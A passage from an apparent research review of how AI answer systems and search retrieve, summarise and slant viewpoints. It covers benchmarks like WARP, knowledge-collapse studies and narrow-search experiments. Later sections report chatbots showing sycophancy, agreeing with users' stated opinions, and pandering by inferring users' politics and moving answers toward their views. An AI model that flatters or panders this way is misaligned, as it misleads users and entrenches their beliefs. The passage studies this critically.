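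Zhao and colleagues changed the embeddings by projecting queries and texts onto the direction of the requested perspective, so that a word like "opposes" counted for more in the comparison. Essays that a language model wrote from the retrieved documents then followed that perspective more closely, with a 29.9% higher correlation. Embeddings therefore carry some information about stance, but the subject of the text usually outweighs it.

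*Beyond Single Embeddings* (2025) addresses a different limitation. An ordinary retriever turns a query into one point, which can't be close to two groups of documents that lie far apart. A model trained to produce several embeddings per query did better than a single-embedding model, though by less on real data than on artificial data. The improvement was largest where the target documents differed most from one another. The method may therefore help less with contested questions, because passages that disagree about the same subject tend to have similar embeddings.

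### Newer retrievers and the asker's politics

PIR and BERDS tested models that developers have since replaced. Tang, Deas and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Sensitivity to Identity Signals in Queries*, tested five embedding models, including Qwen3-Embedding-8B, Llama-Nemotron-8B and OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large, with BM25 for comparison. They tested whether a retriever returns different news articles to people who reveal different politics in their questions, and did not repeat the earlier benchmarks.

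Their corpus held about 17,000 articles, with equal numbers from the left and the right on each story. A language model wrote 3,723 pairs of questions, and both questions in a pair dealt with the same aspect of the same story. In one pair, the left-leaning question asks whether a higher minimum wage is a fair way to reduce inequality, and the right-leaning one asks whether it would distribute job losses unfairly. For the ten articles retrieved, the researchers calculated

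lean = (right-leaning articles − left-leaning articles) / 10

and compared the two questions. With all six retrievers, the results leaned towards the asker's side.

The difference was very small, ranging from 0.023 to 0.045 on a scale where the largest possible difference is 2. Swapping one left-leaning article for a right-leaning one changes the lean by 0.2, so the effect amounts to one swapped article in every four to nine pairs of questions. The researchers found the same tendency in 2,552 real questions from two Reddit forums, one for asking liberals and one for asking conservatives. For Qwen3 and one other model, differences in vocabulary between the two groups could explain the gap in the Reddit questions.

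A small political cue in a question is therefore not enough to fill the results with one side. But the paired questions are about the same topic, while people with opposing views often ask about different things. Someone who searches for job losses will get different articles from someone who searches for inequality, even if the retriever ignores politics.

These benchmarks test single components, so their figures are not failure rates for products. BERDS gives a retriever one query and takes five short passages. ChatGPT or Google's AI Mode may rewrite the question, search several times, rank the results by authority and read whole pages, and the language model can add what it learned in training. A product built on a retriever with 40% coverage could therefore mention both sides in far more than 40% of its answers. It could also mention both sides less often, if it finds both but leaves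 one out of a short summary. Only tests of finished answers can show how much a component's weakness affects what readers see.

### Choosing documents to match a population

WARP is meant to correct the balance after retrieval by changing which of the retrieved documents the language model receives. O-RAG, the earlier system from the same company, instead changed how documents were indexed.

A language model first labels every document in the collection with the subjects it discusses and rates the opinion on each subject on a seven-point scale from −30 (strongly negative) to +30 (strongly positive). The distribution of these ratings for each subject is the target. For each question, an ordinary search returns 200 candidate documents. If they underrepresent one part of the scale, WARP can run an extra search for it, such as one for the biggest complaints about a hotel's breakfast. It then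 builds the final set one document at a time, each time adding the one that brings the set closest to the target in Wasserstein distance.

Suppose 60% of guests rate a breakfast at +20 and 40% rate it at −20, for an average of +4. The system first picks a satisfied guest, whose rating is 16 away from that average, rather than a dissatisfied one, whose rating is 24 away. It then picks a dissatisfied guest, which brings the average of its picks to 0, 4 away from the overall average. It keeps alternating, and after five picks it has three satisfied guests and two dissatisfied ones, which matches the 60/40 split exactly. An ordinary search might have returned five satisfied guests.

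Thakur and colleagues tested the method with 156 questions on three collections. These are the distances from the target for sets of 20 documents:

| Collection | Ordinary search | WARP | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forum for Amazon sellers | 10.33 | 5.86 | 43% |
| Hotel reviews | 13.60 | 2.76 | 80% |
| Car reviews | 13.33 | 4.14 | 69% |

Much of the gain on hotels came from dropping documents about other subjects. That step alone reduced the distance to 7.38, and matching the distribution reduced it further to 2.76. The forum result is weaker than it looks because it came from a version of WARP that does not require documents to be on topic, and more than half of the documents it selected did not discuss the subject of the question. The version that filters by subject reduced the distance by only 14%.

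The target and the score both depend on labels from a language model, so a consistent labelling error could make the method look better than it is. To check this, Thakur and colleagues compared the hotel labels with the guests' own star ratings and found that they agreed well. If the target were built from the star ratings instead, WARP would still reduce the distance to it by at least 47%.

To test whether readers would notice, the researchers had a language model write answers from five documents and asked a panel of five other models which answer was fairer. The version of WARP used for hotels won 51 comparisons with ordinary search, lost 8 and tied 97, so it won 86% of the decided comparisons but only a third of the total. A simpler method, which spreads the documents as widely as possible along the scale without a target, won 89% of its decided comparisons. WARP did better than this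 method only when the judges were told to reward answers that reflected how common each view was.

Thakur and colleagues tested WARP only on subjects where at least 10% of opinions were in the minority. When a minority is smaller than that, the set of five documents that most closely matches the split of opinion leaves it out. The results therefore do not show how WARP would treat a view held by 5% of people.

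### The range of claims in answers

A set of varied documents can still lead to a narrow answer, so some researchers measure the answers themselves. Much of this work responds to a worry that Peterson (2025) raised in *AI and the problem of knowledge collapse*. Language models tend to produce what is typical of their training data. If people rely on them because they are cheap and convenient, and later systems are trained on the results, rare ideas could gradually drop out of circulation, which Peterson calls "knowledge collapse". Accuracy scores might not reveal it. *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* points out that a system can answer correctly every time and still narrow people's access to knowledge by always giving the same explanation.

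*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the University of Copenhagen, is the largest test so far. It covers 27 models, from early versions of Llama to GPT-5, and 155 topics, of which 30 are general, such as nuclear weapons, and 125 concern important people and events in 12 countries. For each topic, the researchers gave each model 200 differently worded requests, once without retrieval and once with passages from the top 20 search results, and collected 1.7 million answers in total.

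A language model then broke the answers, three sentences at a time, into 70 million separate claims. Another model grouped claims that implied each other, so "The Berlin Wall fell in 1989" and "1989 was the year the Berlin Wall came down" count as one. In a check on 15,000 samples, an automated judge gave the groups an average of 4.17 out of 5 for quality and found that they had missed about 14% of the claims they should have included.

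Counting the groups would give a claim that appears once in a thousand answers the same weight as one that appears in all of them. Wright and colleagues therefore used Hill–Shannon diversity, which ecologists use to compare the variety of species in different places:

D = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the share of all claims that fall into group i. If four groups are equally common, D is 4. If one group makes up 85% of the claims and the other three 5% each, D is only 1.8, because a reader would mostly see the same claim. The researchers also reduced the samples until each covered the same estimated share of its source's full range of claims. Without that step, a varied source would look less varied than it is, because its sample would miss many of the rare claims.

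They compared the models with the text of up to 40 pages from a Google search on each topic. Every model was less diverse than the search results. GPT-5 came closest, with an average diversity of 2,621 against 3,110 for search, so search was 18.7% more diverse. A University of Copenhagen press article, *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026), incorrectly describes GPT-5 as 18.7% less varied than Google; the correct figure is 15.7%. The real gap is probably larger, because search had more rare claims than the sample could show.

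Retrieval made answers considerably more diverse, raising a typical model's score from about 940 to about 1,600. Larger models gave less diverse answers than smaller ones from the same period, perhaps because they memorise more and so repeat the same material. But size alone can't determine diversity, since GPT-5 is presumably among the largest of the 27 models and gave the most diverse answers.

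Diversity also rose with each generation in every model family except Qwen, and the largest increases were in the newest models, GPT-5 and Gemma 3. This is evidence against the simplest version of knowledge collapse, in which models get steadily narrower. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, so current models may have closed some of the remaining gap.

The comparison with search describes what many users would see collectively. Few people read 40 pages on one topic, and most people who search open one page or none. A single answer from GPT-5 could easily contain more than the one page a person would have opened through search. The study doesn't test this, because it compares whole collections of answers and pages.

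A count of claims is also a poor guide to the number of viewpoints. An answer about cochlear implants could make twenty claims about electrodes, costs and recovery times and never mention that some Deaf adults oppose early surgery. The count also includes false claims, so some of the extra diversity of web pages may be mistakes. A narrow range of claims may mean that views are missing, but someone still has to check which ones.

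### Countries, dialects and identity groups

In the study by Wright and colleagues, retrieval improved answers about the United States, India, Russia, France and China more than answers about the other countries. The researchers searched from the United States. Answers improved more for countries with more varied search results (correlation 0.73). A system that searches from one place can therefore broaden its answers about well-covered countries while doing little for the rest.

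The researchers also compared the models' claims with Wikipedia articles in English and in the local language. The claims matched the English articles significantly more for five of the eight countries, and did not match the local ones significantly more for any. This suggests that an English speaker who asks about an event in another country mostly gets the English-language account. The test favoured that outcome somewhat, because all the questions were in English and a topic qualified only if it had a reasonably good English Wikipedia article. Someone who asks in the local language might get a different answer.

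PIR contains a similar test for news. Each query is for an article on a given subject from a given country, and the corpus has the same number of articles from each country. One retriever had about an 80% chance of finding the right article for Colombia or Brazil and about a 20% chance for France or Guatemala. The pattern doesn't follow wealth or influence, since France and Guatemala were both at the bottom, and Zhao and colleagues don't explain it. But it shows that a retriever can perform badly for some countries even when the corpus has equally many articles from each.

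Dialect can also affect retrieval. Tang and colleagues took 4,999 questions that patients had put to doctors online and used software to rewrite them with features of African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. Six retrievers then searched for the doctor's original reply among 112,165 others. The score for each question is 1/r, where r is the position of the right reply, so first place scores 1 and second place 0.5. All six retrievers scored lower on the rewritten questions, by an average of 0.023 to 0.051. The larger drop is equivalent to the right reply slipping from first to second place for about one question in ten.

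Automatic rewriting can produce clumsy sentences, which may exaggerate the effect. But real questions in African American Language also scored 0.034 to 0.091 worse than those in mainstream English, although the two groups of patients often asked about different problems. Translating the questions into mainstream English before the search did not close the gap.

These patients got worse results because of how they wrote, regardless of their opinions. The reverse case matters more for minority viewpoints. A post written in African American Language might rank lower for questions asked in mainstream English, which would leave the writer's experience out of everybody's answers. The experiment could not test this because all the documents were replies from doctors.

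Work on sexual minorities goes back to the first version of ChatGPT. In *The Chat-Chamber Effect*, Jacob, Kerrigan and Bastos (2025) asked 114 people in India and Ireland to look up openly LGBTQIA+ politicians using either Google or ChatGPT 3.5, which could not search the web. Unlike the benchmarks, the study had human participants, but its main result is a count of wrong answers.

In India, 25 people used each tool. ChatGPT correctly identified the first LGBTQIA+ member of a state assembly for 3 users, and Google did for 24. ChatGPT was wrong every time about whether village councils had ever had LGBTQIA+ members, whereas 21 Google users found the right answer. In Ireland, ChatGPT mostly advised people to consult official websites or LGBTQIA+ organisations. It named the country's gay former prime minister only eight times and wrongly described some other politicians as gay or lesbian.

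Jacob and colleagues coined "Chat-Chamber" for a situation in which a chatbot gives people false information that suits their beliefs and they accept it without checking. Some of the 23 people they interviewed believed the false labels, and one found it natural that India's parliament had several LGBTQIA+ members, because acceptance was growing. But the most common error was to state that India had never elected an LGBTQIA+ politician, as 16 of the 22 wrong answers about state assemblies did. More than half of the interviewees called themselves liberal, so this answer was unlikely to suit their beliefs. It fits viewpoint erasure better than an echo chamber, because it left real people out of the record.

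Errors like these may begin with the training data. Jacob and colleagues cite a 2021 analysis of C4, a widely used collection of web text, which found that a filter against offensive language had also removed pages about gay and lesbian people because it treated words such as "queer" as toxic. A model trained only on the filtered text can't learn from those pages. Retrieval should help with simple questions about who held office, because most of the answers were easy to find on Google. The error rates come from a 2022 model and are weak evidence about current systems.

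### When systems retrieve pages that AI wrote

Retrieval makes answers more varied only as long as the pages it finds are more varied than what the model would write unaided. Wright and colleagues warn that this benefit could disappear if AI-written text fills the corpus, and answer systems already cite such text. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text, classified about 16% of the pages these systems cited as AI-generated. The share was highest for questions about the environment.

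Graphite's *AI Search Collapse* gives a much higher figure for ChatGPT, 38.9% of cited pages in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Graphite is a marketing firm, and most of its questions ask for comparisons of products, businesses or people, such as the best restaurants in a city. Companies have a strong motive to publish AI-written pages on these subjects. For its more general questions, the share was 20.6% in January and 27.5% in June. Graphite also used a different detector and counted pages that mixed human and AI writing, so its figures are not directly comparable with the 16%.

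The danger of AI-written pages lies in repetition, even though any one page may be accurate and balanced. Suppose a model mentions a certain view in one answer out of ten, and people turn ten of its answers into web pages. The chance that none of the pages mentions the view is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. If none does and the pages replace the original sources, the view can return only if the model produces it from what it learned in training.

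Graphite simulated this process with 1,019 questions. A model answered each question ten times from real web pages. The researchers then had it turn its answers into articles, put these among the sources and asked again. In the mildest version, they added one article at a time to a growing pool and used a search tool to select sources from it. In the other two versions, the new articles replaced the original pages, either one by one or all at once.

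In 79.6% of 1,528 runs, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. In one set of runs, the share of answer pairs that paraphrased each other rose from 22% to 89%. When Graphite asked for the best streamers on the video site Twitch, some names that had appeared in many of the first answers vanished, and one that had appeared in half of them ended up in all. The models also cited their own articles more often than the number of those articles would predict, even when Graphite controlled for quality. In runs without self-written articles, the answers stayed as varied as before.

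The simulation shows that the loop can happen, but its assumptions make it happen quickly. Two of the three versions guarantee that the model will receive its own articles. Every article comes from the same model answering the same question, whereas real AI-written pages come from many models and from people with different aims.

"Collapse" here also means that repeated answers became alike, which is not quite the same as losing viewpoints. A system that gave every parent the same careful account of all three positions on cochlear implants would count as collapsed. The disappearing streamers are more worrying because they were in the original sources. How fast anything similar happens on the real web depends largely on how much people themselves keep publishing, which Graphite's simulation sets to zero.

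## Experiments on confirmation: leading questions and agreeable answers

Benchmarks measure what a retriever returns for a given question, but people choose their own questions, and their beliefs may affect what they ask. Researchers have tested whether people who hold a belief type queries that reflect it, get results that match those queries, and finish with the belief unchanged.

Leung and Urminsky (2025), in *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating*, ran 21 studies of this chain, 14 of them preregistered, with 9,906 participants in total. They call the chain the narrow search effect. The slant comes from the user's own words, so unlike a filter bubble, the effect needs no personal data.

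### From belief to query

In Study 1a, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics and wrote search queries to learn more. An assistant unaware of the hypothesis then rated the direction of each query, for example from "more related to health risks" to "more related to health benefits". Most queries were neutral. The share with a slant ranged from 9% for crime rates to 34% for the economic effects of the coronavirus.

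The slanted queries tended to match what the person already believed, but only weakly. The correlation between belief and query direction ranged from 0.13 to 0.24, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. Belief accounted for about 2% to 6% of the variation in query direction.

The link was stronger when people chose the subject themselves. In Study 1b, 713 people named a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about, and the correlation rose to 0.34. Only 8% said they had worded the query to confirm what they believed, and excluding them lowered the correlation only slightly, to 0.31. Their responses fit the idea that most slanted queries are unintentional, though people may not notice or admit to such a motive.

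### From query to belief

Leung and Urminsky tested the effect of slanted queries by assigning them at random. In Studies 2a to 2f, 1,658 people searched Google for one of two opposite phrases, such as "nuclear energy is good" or "nuclear energy is bad", and then rated their beliefs. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average before the search, so a later difference in belief must come from the phrase or its results.

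The table gives that difference as Cohen's d, the gap between the two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The last column comes from Study 3, in which 774 people read an answer from ChatGPT 3.5 instead of Google results.

| Topic | Slanted queries in Study 1a | Correlation of query with belief | Effect of assigned query on Google (d) | Effect with ChatGPT 3.5 (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
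| Health effects of caffeine | 25% | 0.13 | 1.08 | 0.1 (probably a misprint) |
| Future gas prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Future crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 | 0.53 |
| Impact of nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Economic effects of coronavirus | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 | not tested |
| Effects of bitcoin on society | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 | not tested |

These effects are large for a single search. With a d of 1.39, the average person who searched "nuclear energy is good" ended up more favourable than about 92% of those who searched the opposite phrase. With a d of 0.29, the figure is about 61%.

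Leung and Urminsky tested whether the assigned phrase itself influenced people by hinting at what the researchers wanted to hear. They showed 251 people the same balanced page of results about caffeine and told each person that it came from a search for benefits, for risks or for both. Beliefs did not differ between the three groups, so the content of the results must have caused the effect.

The results could also change what people did. In Study 5, 346 students in the Netherlands searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine and then chose an energy drink to take home. Of those who had read about benefits, 52% took the caffeinated one, compared with 36% of those who had read about risks.

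Two of the published effect sizes can't be right. In Study 2g, 674 people searched for a food or drink of their choice on a custom search engine, which secretly replaced their query with a search for its benefits or its risks. The average beliefs afterwards were 4.30 and 3.62, and the paper gives a d of 1.97. But it also gives a test statistic of t(672) = 4.51, which implies

d ≈ 2t / √df = (2 × 4.51) / √672 ≈ 0.35

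The printed 1.97 is probably the standard deviation, because 0.68 / 1.97 is also about 0.35. The corrected figure matters because this study was closer to ordinary use than the studies that assigned phrases, and its effect was smaller than all but one of theirs.

The other error is in the caffeine result for ChatGPT. The paper gives a d of 0.1 and a p-value below 0.001, but with about 97 people in each group, a result that significant needs a d of nearly 0.5. A misplaced decimal point would explain the mismatch if the true value is near 1.0. The other three ChatGPT effects were close to 0.5. The ChatGPT effect was well below the Google effect for nuclear energy but above it for crime rates, so the study gives no clear sign that ChatGPT made the problem better or worse.

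ChatGPT had this effect even though its answers mentioned the other side. When asked about the benefits of caffeine, for example, it added that too much can cause insomnia and a fast heartbeat. In Chicago Booth Review's *Should AI Disagree with You?* (2026), Urminsky describes a typical answer as about three paragraphs answering the question, then a brief caveat, and suggests that readers respond to the relative weight of the evidence. An answer with three paragraphs on the benefits of cochlear implants and a last line about objections in the Deaf community would pass a test that only checked whether both views appeared. It might still leave a parent with much the same impression as an answer that omitted the objections.

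### The whole chain

Experiments with assigned search phrases can show the effect of a slanted query, but most people in Study 1a did not write one. In Study 4, Leung and Urminsky therefore asked 751 people what they believed about caffeine and had them write their own search query. Half then searched Google with that query, and the other half searched for "caffeine health benefits and risks".

Beliefs before the search predicted beliefs afterwards in both groups, with a slope of 0.64 for people who used their own queries and 0.55 for those who used the balanced one. On average, two people who started two points apart would end 1.28 points apart after using their own queries and 1.10 points apart after using the balanced one. Some of the narrowing in both groups would happen without any search, since people rarely give the same rating twice, so the effect of the queries is the 0.18-point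 difference between the groups.

That difference is statistically significant (p = 0.029), but the direction of the query explained only 0.045 of the 0.64 slope, or about 7%. On this evidence, beliefs about caffeine persisted mostly for reasons other than narrow searches. Many participants probably saw nothing that gave them reason to change their minds.

The effect may differ on topics that people feel strongly about. Leung and Urminsky chose subjects on which people's beliefs can change, and they warn that people may dismiss opposing evidence on more polarised ones. Both slanted queries and balanced results would then have less influence on beliefs.

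Some experiments with ordinary web search found no confirmation effect. In *Can “Googling” correct misbelief?*, searching reduced belief in misinformation about South Korea and Zainichi Koreans, who are ethnic Koreans living in Japan. The reduction was largest among people who were inclined to believe the misinformation and were told to look for support for it, though their feelings towards the people concerned grew more negative. *Characterizing the Influence of Confirmation Bias on Web Search Behavior* reports that beliefs barely changed after a search, whether or not the researchers had first induced a bias. Both results suggest that a wish to confirm something matters less than the wording of the query and the pages it returns.

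### Warning the user or broadening the results

Study 6 tested the simplest remedy for any harm from slanted queries, which is to get people to search again. Participants' beliefs were as closely tied to their original beliefs after a second search as after one search. The study had only 130 participants, too few to rule out a modest benefit.

Asking people to think about the opposite query worked better. In Study 7, 431 people searched for either the benefits or the risks of caffeine. When they considered only afterwards how the other query might have changed their beliefs, the two groups ended 1.67 points apart. When they considered this before searching, the gap nearly halved, to 0.87 points. Leung and Urminsky stress that the effect did not disappear, and in the interview Urminsky says that making people aware "didn't seem to work very well". Somebody also has to ask the question every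 time, and people soon learn to ignore such prompts.

*MetaCues* (2026) describes an AI search tool with cues meant to encourage critical thinking. In a test with 146 people, the cues made no significant difference to how many queries participants wrote.

The alternative is to change only what the system returns. Leung and Urminsky tried this in four studies. In Study 9a, for example, a custom search engine alternated results for the participant's own query with results for "caffeine health risks and benefits". In Study 9b, 793 people asked a chatbot how age affects mental abilities. ChatGPT had a hidden instruction to give half of them the most relevant and accurate answer, and the rest a balanced answer with pros, cons and several perspectives. Both versions had a limit of about 250 words.

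Broader material changed people's beliefs in all four studies. On average, participants rated how mental abilities change with age at 3.98 with the balanced chatbot and 3.40 with the narrow one, where higher numbers mean a more positive view. They found the broad answers as useful and relevant as the narrow ones, which is encouraging for designers who might worry that users would resent material they hadn't asked for.

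A change in average belief is weak evidence against echo chambers, though, because everyone's belief could rise by half a point and people would still disagree just as much. Something like this may have happened with caffeine. In Study 8a, people who saw results for their own queries ended up about as negative as those who saw only risks, which suggests that ordinary searches on the subject shared a negative tilt. Broader results either corrected this tilt or introduced a different one. Only Study 4 directly tested whether a balanced query weakens the link between old and new beliefs, and the benefit was small. None of the studies shows that the more positive beliefs were more accurate.

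An answer system can also broaden the user's query. Leung and Urminsky noticed that an early AI version of Microsoft's Bing changed "nuclear energy is good" to "nuclear energy pros and cons". Bing did not do this for every query, and in a study of 296 people they again found the narrow search effect for caffeine. Urminsky told Chicago Booth Review that the effect disappeared on topics where Bing did rewrite the query in balanced form. Most answer systems already rewrite queries, so this remedy would be easy to add.

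A "pros and cons" query covers only two sides, however, and some questions have more. The query "cochlear implant benefits and risks" would probably return hospital pages about better hearing and the risk of infection. The view that a deaf child needs a sign language first is neither a benefit nor a medical risk of the device, so a system could balance the query and still miss that view. Leung and Urminsky also point out that when a broad answer draws on unreliable pages, it can expose some users to misinformation that their own narrow query would have avoided.

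### Whether chat makes questions more slanted

People write to a chatbot differently from how they write in a search box. Sharma, Liao and Xiao (2024), in *Generative Echo Chamber?*, tested whether this makes their questions more one-sided. They asked 115 people in the United States to research one of three policy topics: universal health care, federal funding for sanctuary cities (which limit their cooperation with immigration enforcement), or student debt relief. Participants had to make at least three queries and then write a short essay.

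Some participants used an ordinary search page, some a chatbot built on GPT-4, and some the same chatbot with links to its sources. All three systems drew on the same 47 documents for each topic, of which 18 supported the policy, 20 opposed it and 9 were neutral. The researchers instructed the chatbot to stay neutral, so any slant had to come mainly from the users.

Sharma and colleagues subtracted the share of each person's queries that went against their existing view from the share that agreed with it. This difference averaged 1.5% with ordinary search, 15.0% with the chatbot and 16.2% with the chatbot that gave links. Participants made about three and a half queries each with the chatbots, so for them that is roughly one extra confirming query for every two people.

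Participants' messages to the chatbot were longer and more opinionated than search queries. One person complained about greedy, overpriced colleges before asking whether that was the real issue. Showing sources made no difference, perhaps because participants followed only 0.43 links per session on average.

The slanted questions did not visibly change what people concluded. Their attitudes hardly moved in any group, and their essays leaned towards their original view by about 35% in all three. But the groups differed when they later read two new articles, one on each side, and rated their agreement with each on a five-point scale. People who had used ordinary search rated the article that matched their view 0.8 points higher than the opposing one, while those who had used a chatbot rated it 1.8 to 1.9 points higher. Trust in the articles showed a similar difference, though it was statistically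 clear only for the chatbot with links.

The ratings are hard to interpret because attitudes and essays stayed the same. A single session may make people more defensive before it changes their stated view. However, each group had only about 40 people, and the researchers did not measure their reactions to such articles before the session. They also compared group averages, which cannot show whether the people who asked the most slanted questions also rated the articles most unevenly.

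The query measure may also exaggerate the difference between chat and search, because search users can be selective later, when they decide what to open. Search users opened an average of 4.5 articles that agreed with them and 3.3 that did not, so 58% of the articles they opened agreed with them. Of the time chatbot users spent reading agreeing or opposing answers, 60% went to agreeing ones. Articles opened and reading time are different measures, but the similar percentages may help explain why the essays were similar.

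*Can AI Chat Replace Traditional Search?* (2026) reports a more recent experiment on a nonpolitical subject, using a site for live events with three sections: music, sports, and arts and theatre. People who used a chatbot explored fewer sections than people who used traditional search, and more often asked for events that the site did not have. The site kept no user profiles and did not try to guess what users wanted. People who have to think of every request may miss options that a page of listings would have shown them.

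### Chatbots that take a side

In a second experiment, Sharma and colleagues slanted the chatbot by giving it only neutral documents and documents from one side, and telling it to favor that side. About a third of the participants got a chatbot that agreed with their existing view, and another third got one that challenged it. The researchers reused the 75 chatbot users from the first experiment as the neutral group. The paper's introduction gives a total of 213 people, but the group sizes add up to 223.

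| Average result | Agreeing chatbot | Neutral chatbot | Challenging chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excess of confirming queries | 42.9% | 15.6% | 12.3% |
| Shift further towards the original attitude | 0.27 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Excess of confirming sentences in the essay | 51.7% | 34.8% | 15.6% |
| Extra agreement with the article on one's own side | 2.44 | 1.84 | 1.51 |
| Extra trust in that article | 1.24 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
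| How much more extreme the opposing article seemed | 1.63 | 1.09 | 1.03 |

The clearest result, in the first row, is that people asked far more confirming questions when the chatbot agreed with them, so slanted answers led to more slanted questions. The attitude shift of 0.27 is small on a six-point scale, and its difference from the neutral group narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.053). Among the article ratings, only agreement differed clearly between people who used the agreeing chatbot and those who used the neutral one.

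Users of the challenging chatbot wrote more balanced essays, but that result was borderline and may only reflect the material they had in front of them. Their queries, attitudes and article ratings were not significantly more balanced than those of people who used the neutral chatbot. Arguing against users therefore seems a poor remedy for one-sided questions, at least within a session of about twenty minutes.

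People also noticed opposition more readily than agreement. On a scale where 3 meant neutral, they rated the agreeing chatbot 3.28 and the neutral one 3.05, a difference that could be due to chance. They rated the challenging chatbot 2.64, significantly below neutral. A system that confirms its users' views may therefore draw few complaints. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) also found a noticeable gap between the stance an AI answer took and the stance readers thought it took.

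Both main studies used systems that are now old. Leung and Urminsky's participants read prepared answers from ChatGPT 3.5, and Sharma and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 from June 2023. Current answer systems may search several times for one question, which could bring in opposing views even when the question is slanted. They also give longer answers and hold longer conversations, which could make the problem worse. *The News with ChatGPT* describes a later experiment in which 921 people in the United States and India got news through GPT-4o or Google News. Those who used GPT-4o felt they had learned more but were worse at spotting misinformation. The experiment did not test slanted questions.

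In a proper replication, people with known beliefs would ask a current product their own questions. Researchers would compare them with people using ordinary search and measure their beliefs again some weeks later. The older results still show how people phrase questions, which is less likely to have changed than the models.

### Agreement with the user

Sharma and colleagues deliberately built a chatbot that agreed with users, but language models also tend to agree without being instructed to, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Urminsky attributes it partly to training. A model learns to produce text that fits the conversation so far, and developers then adjust it towards replies that people rate highly, which often tell people what they want to hear.

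In an early study, *Large Language Models are Echo Chambers*, Nehring, Gabryszak and colleagues (2024) gave five chatbots 333 opinions adapted from tweets about abortion, atheism, climate change and feminism. On average the chatbots agreed with an opinion about three times as often as they disagreed, and the ratio for individual chatbots ranged from 1.6 to 6.2. The newest system was ChatGPT 3.5, and two of the others were small models that few people would use today.

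Newer models still adapt their answers to the user. In *Confirming Our Biases?*, Adas, Tsvilodub and colleagues (2026) tested six of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Nano, and collected 14,400 answers on ten topics. In half of the prompts, the user states a belief and then asks a yes-or-no question about it. The belief is sometimes true (gravity makes objects fall) and sometimes false (gravity does not make objects fall). A model that ignored the belief and always answered correctly would agree with the user exactly half the time, so a rate above 50% indicates that the stated belief sways the model towards agreement.

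Adas and colleagues conclude that the models shifted their answers to suit the prompt, even on factual questions. But half of their prompts told the model to focus on evidence that supported or challenged the user's view. Many users would want a model to follow that instruction, so the prompts that only mention a belief are a better test of sycophancy.

A leading question can also mislead a model when the user states no opinion. *FramingQA* (2026) introduces a benchmark that tests this in law, medicine, finance and robotics, using questions that name either the right answer or a wrong one. The paper distinguishes two causes of a bad reply. A model may give in to social pressure, or it may accept a false assumption in the question and reason from it. Training a model to be less flattering might fix the first problem but not the second.

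Sycophancy seems to influence people's attitudes less than one-sided information does. *AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment on ranked-choice voting, in which voters list candidates in order of preference. The researchers varied how slanted the information was and how sycophantic the AI's messages were. Slanted information had a strong effect on attitudes, and sycophancy had a smaller effect of its own. People who already knew about the voting system were less susceptible to both. Sycophancy may affect people's certainty more than their attitudes, since earlier studies cited in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) found that it raises users' confidence.

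### What the system knows about the user

A chatbot can adapt to views that a user never states. For *AI Pandering* (2026), researchers had language models play users with different politics and talk to ChatGPT and Grok about immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety. The simulated users did not name their ideology, but the chatbots inferred it. They recommended different news sources to left-wing and right-wing users, and expressed different levels of confidence in the same facts. In 60% to 90% of conversations, the chatbots moved towards the user's initial view, most strongly when that view was extreme.

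Because models simulated the users, these figures show how chatbots behave but not what happens to people's beliefs. Simulated users may also reveal their politics more plainly than real ones. Even so, the result shows a gap in the remedies that Leung and Urminsky tested, which all deal with a single query. Rewording the latest question in a balanced way would not remove a slant that had built up over the conversation.

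A chatbot that keeps notes on earlier conversations may be able to infer a person's politics before they type anything in a new one, and could then give a slanted answer to a neutral question. Google's wider use of personal data in Search raises the same possibility. The 60% to 90% range reflects what a chatbot infers during a conversation, so it can't be used to estimate how much stored memory would add to the slant. Memory could also improve an answer. For instance, a system that knows a parent has already read the hospital's advice could look for other information.

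### Summaries and the apparent majority

AI summaries can influence people even when they haven't asked a leading question. In *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025), 2,004 people looked at mock search pages on four publicly debated topics, with or without an AI summary that stressed either benefits or harms. Those who saw a summary reported attitudes, intentions and policy support closer to its stance.

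*First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 278 people on Amazon's AI summaries of product reviews. Participants said they preferred the customers' own reviews, but they often underestimated how much the summaries had affected their opinion. Negative summaries had a larger effect than positive ones.

Summaries of discussions can also change what readers believe other people think. Govers, Sew and colleagues (2026), in *Narratives and Perspectives*, showed 144 people simulated threads about political topics with one of two kinds of AI summary. Summaries that gave the percentages of commenters who agreed and disagreed pushed readers towards the majority's view more than reading the comments alone did. Summaries that described the arguments in prose made polarised threads look more balanced than they were, and their readers changed their opinions less.

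This creates a dilemma in representing minority views fairly. The fidelity term that Agrawal and colleagues proposed requires readers to understand how common each view is, and percentages are the obvious way to show this. But if 80% of commenters favour early implants, showing that number may add to the pressure on the other 20%. A prose summary that gives each side a paragraph avoids the pressure but may suggest that the thread was evenly split. A summary could state the proportions and also explain the minority's reasons in full, but neither tested format did both.

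A summary has to report accurately what share of people hold each view. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) found that AI summaries of public consultations tend to under-represent minority positions. Even accurate percentages describe only the people who commented, though readers can easily take them to describe the whole public.

Summaries may also affect who comments next. In *AI summaries in social media improve dialogue but reduce engagement*, Heseltine, Bail and colleagues (2026) report two preregistered experiments in simulated social media environments. The summaries improved the quality of users' comments but reduced participation. If real forums respond the same way, they will produce fewer of the first-hand accounts that answer systems need to describe what it is like to hold an unusual view.

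## Field data on what readers see

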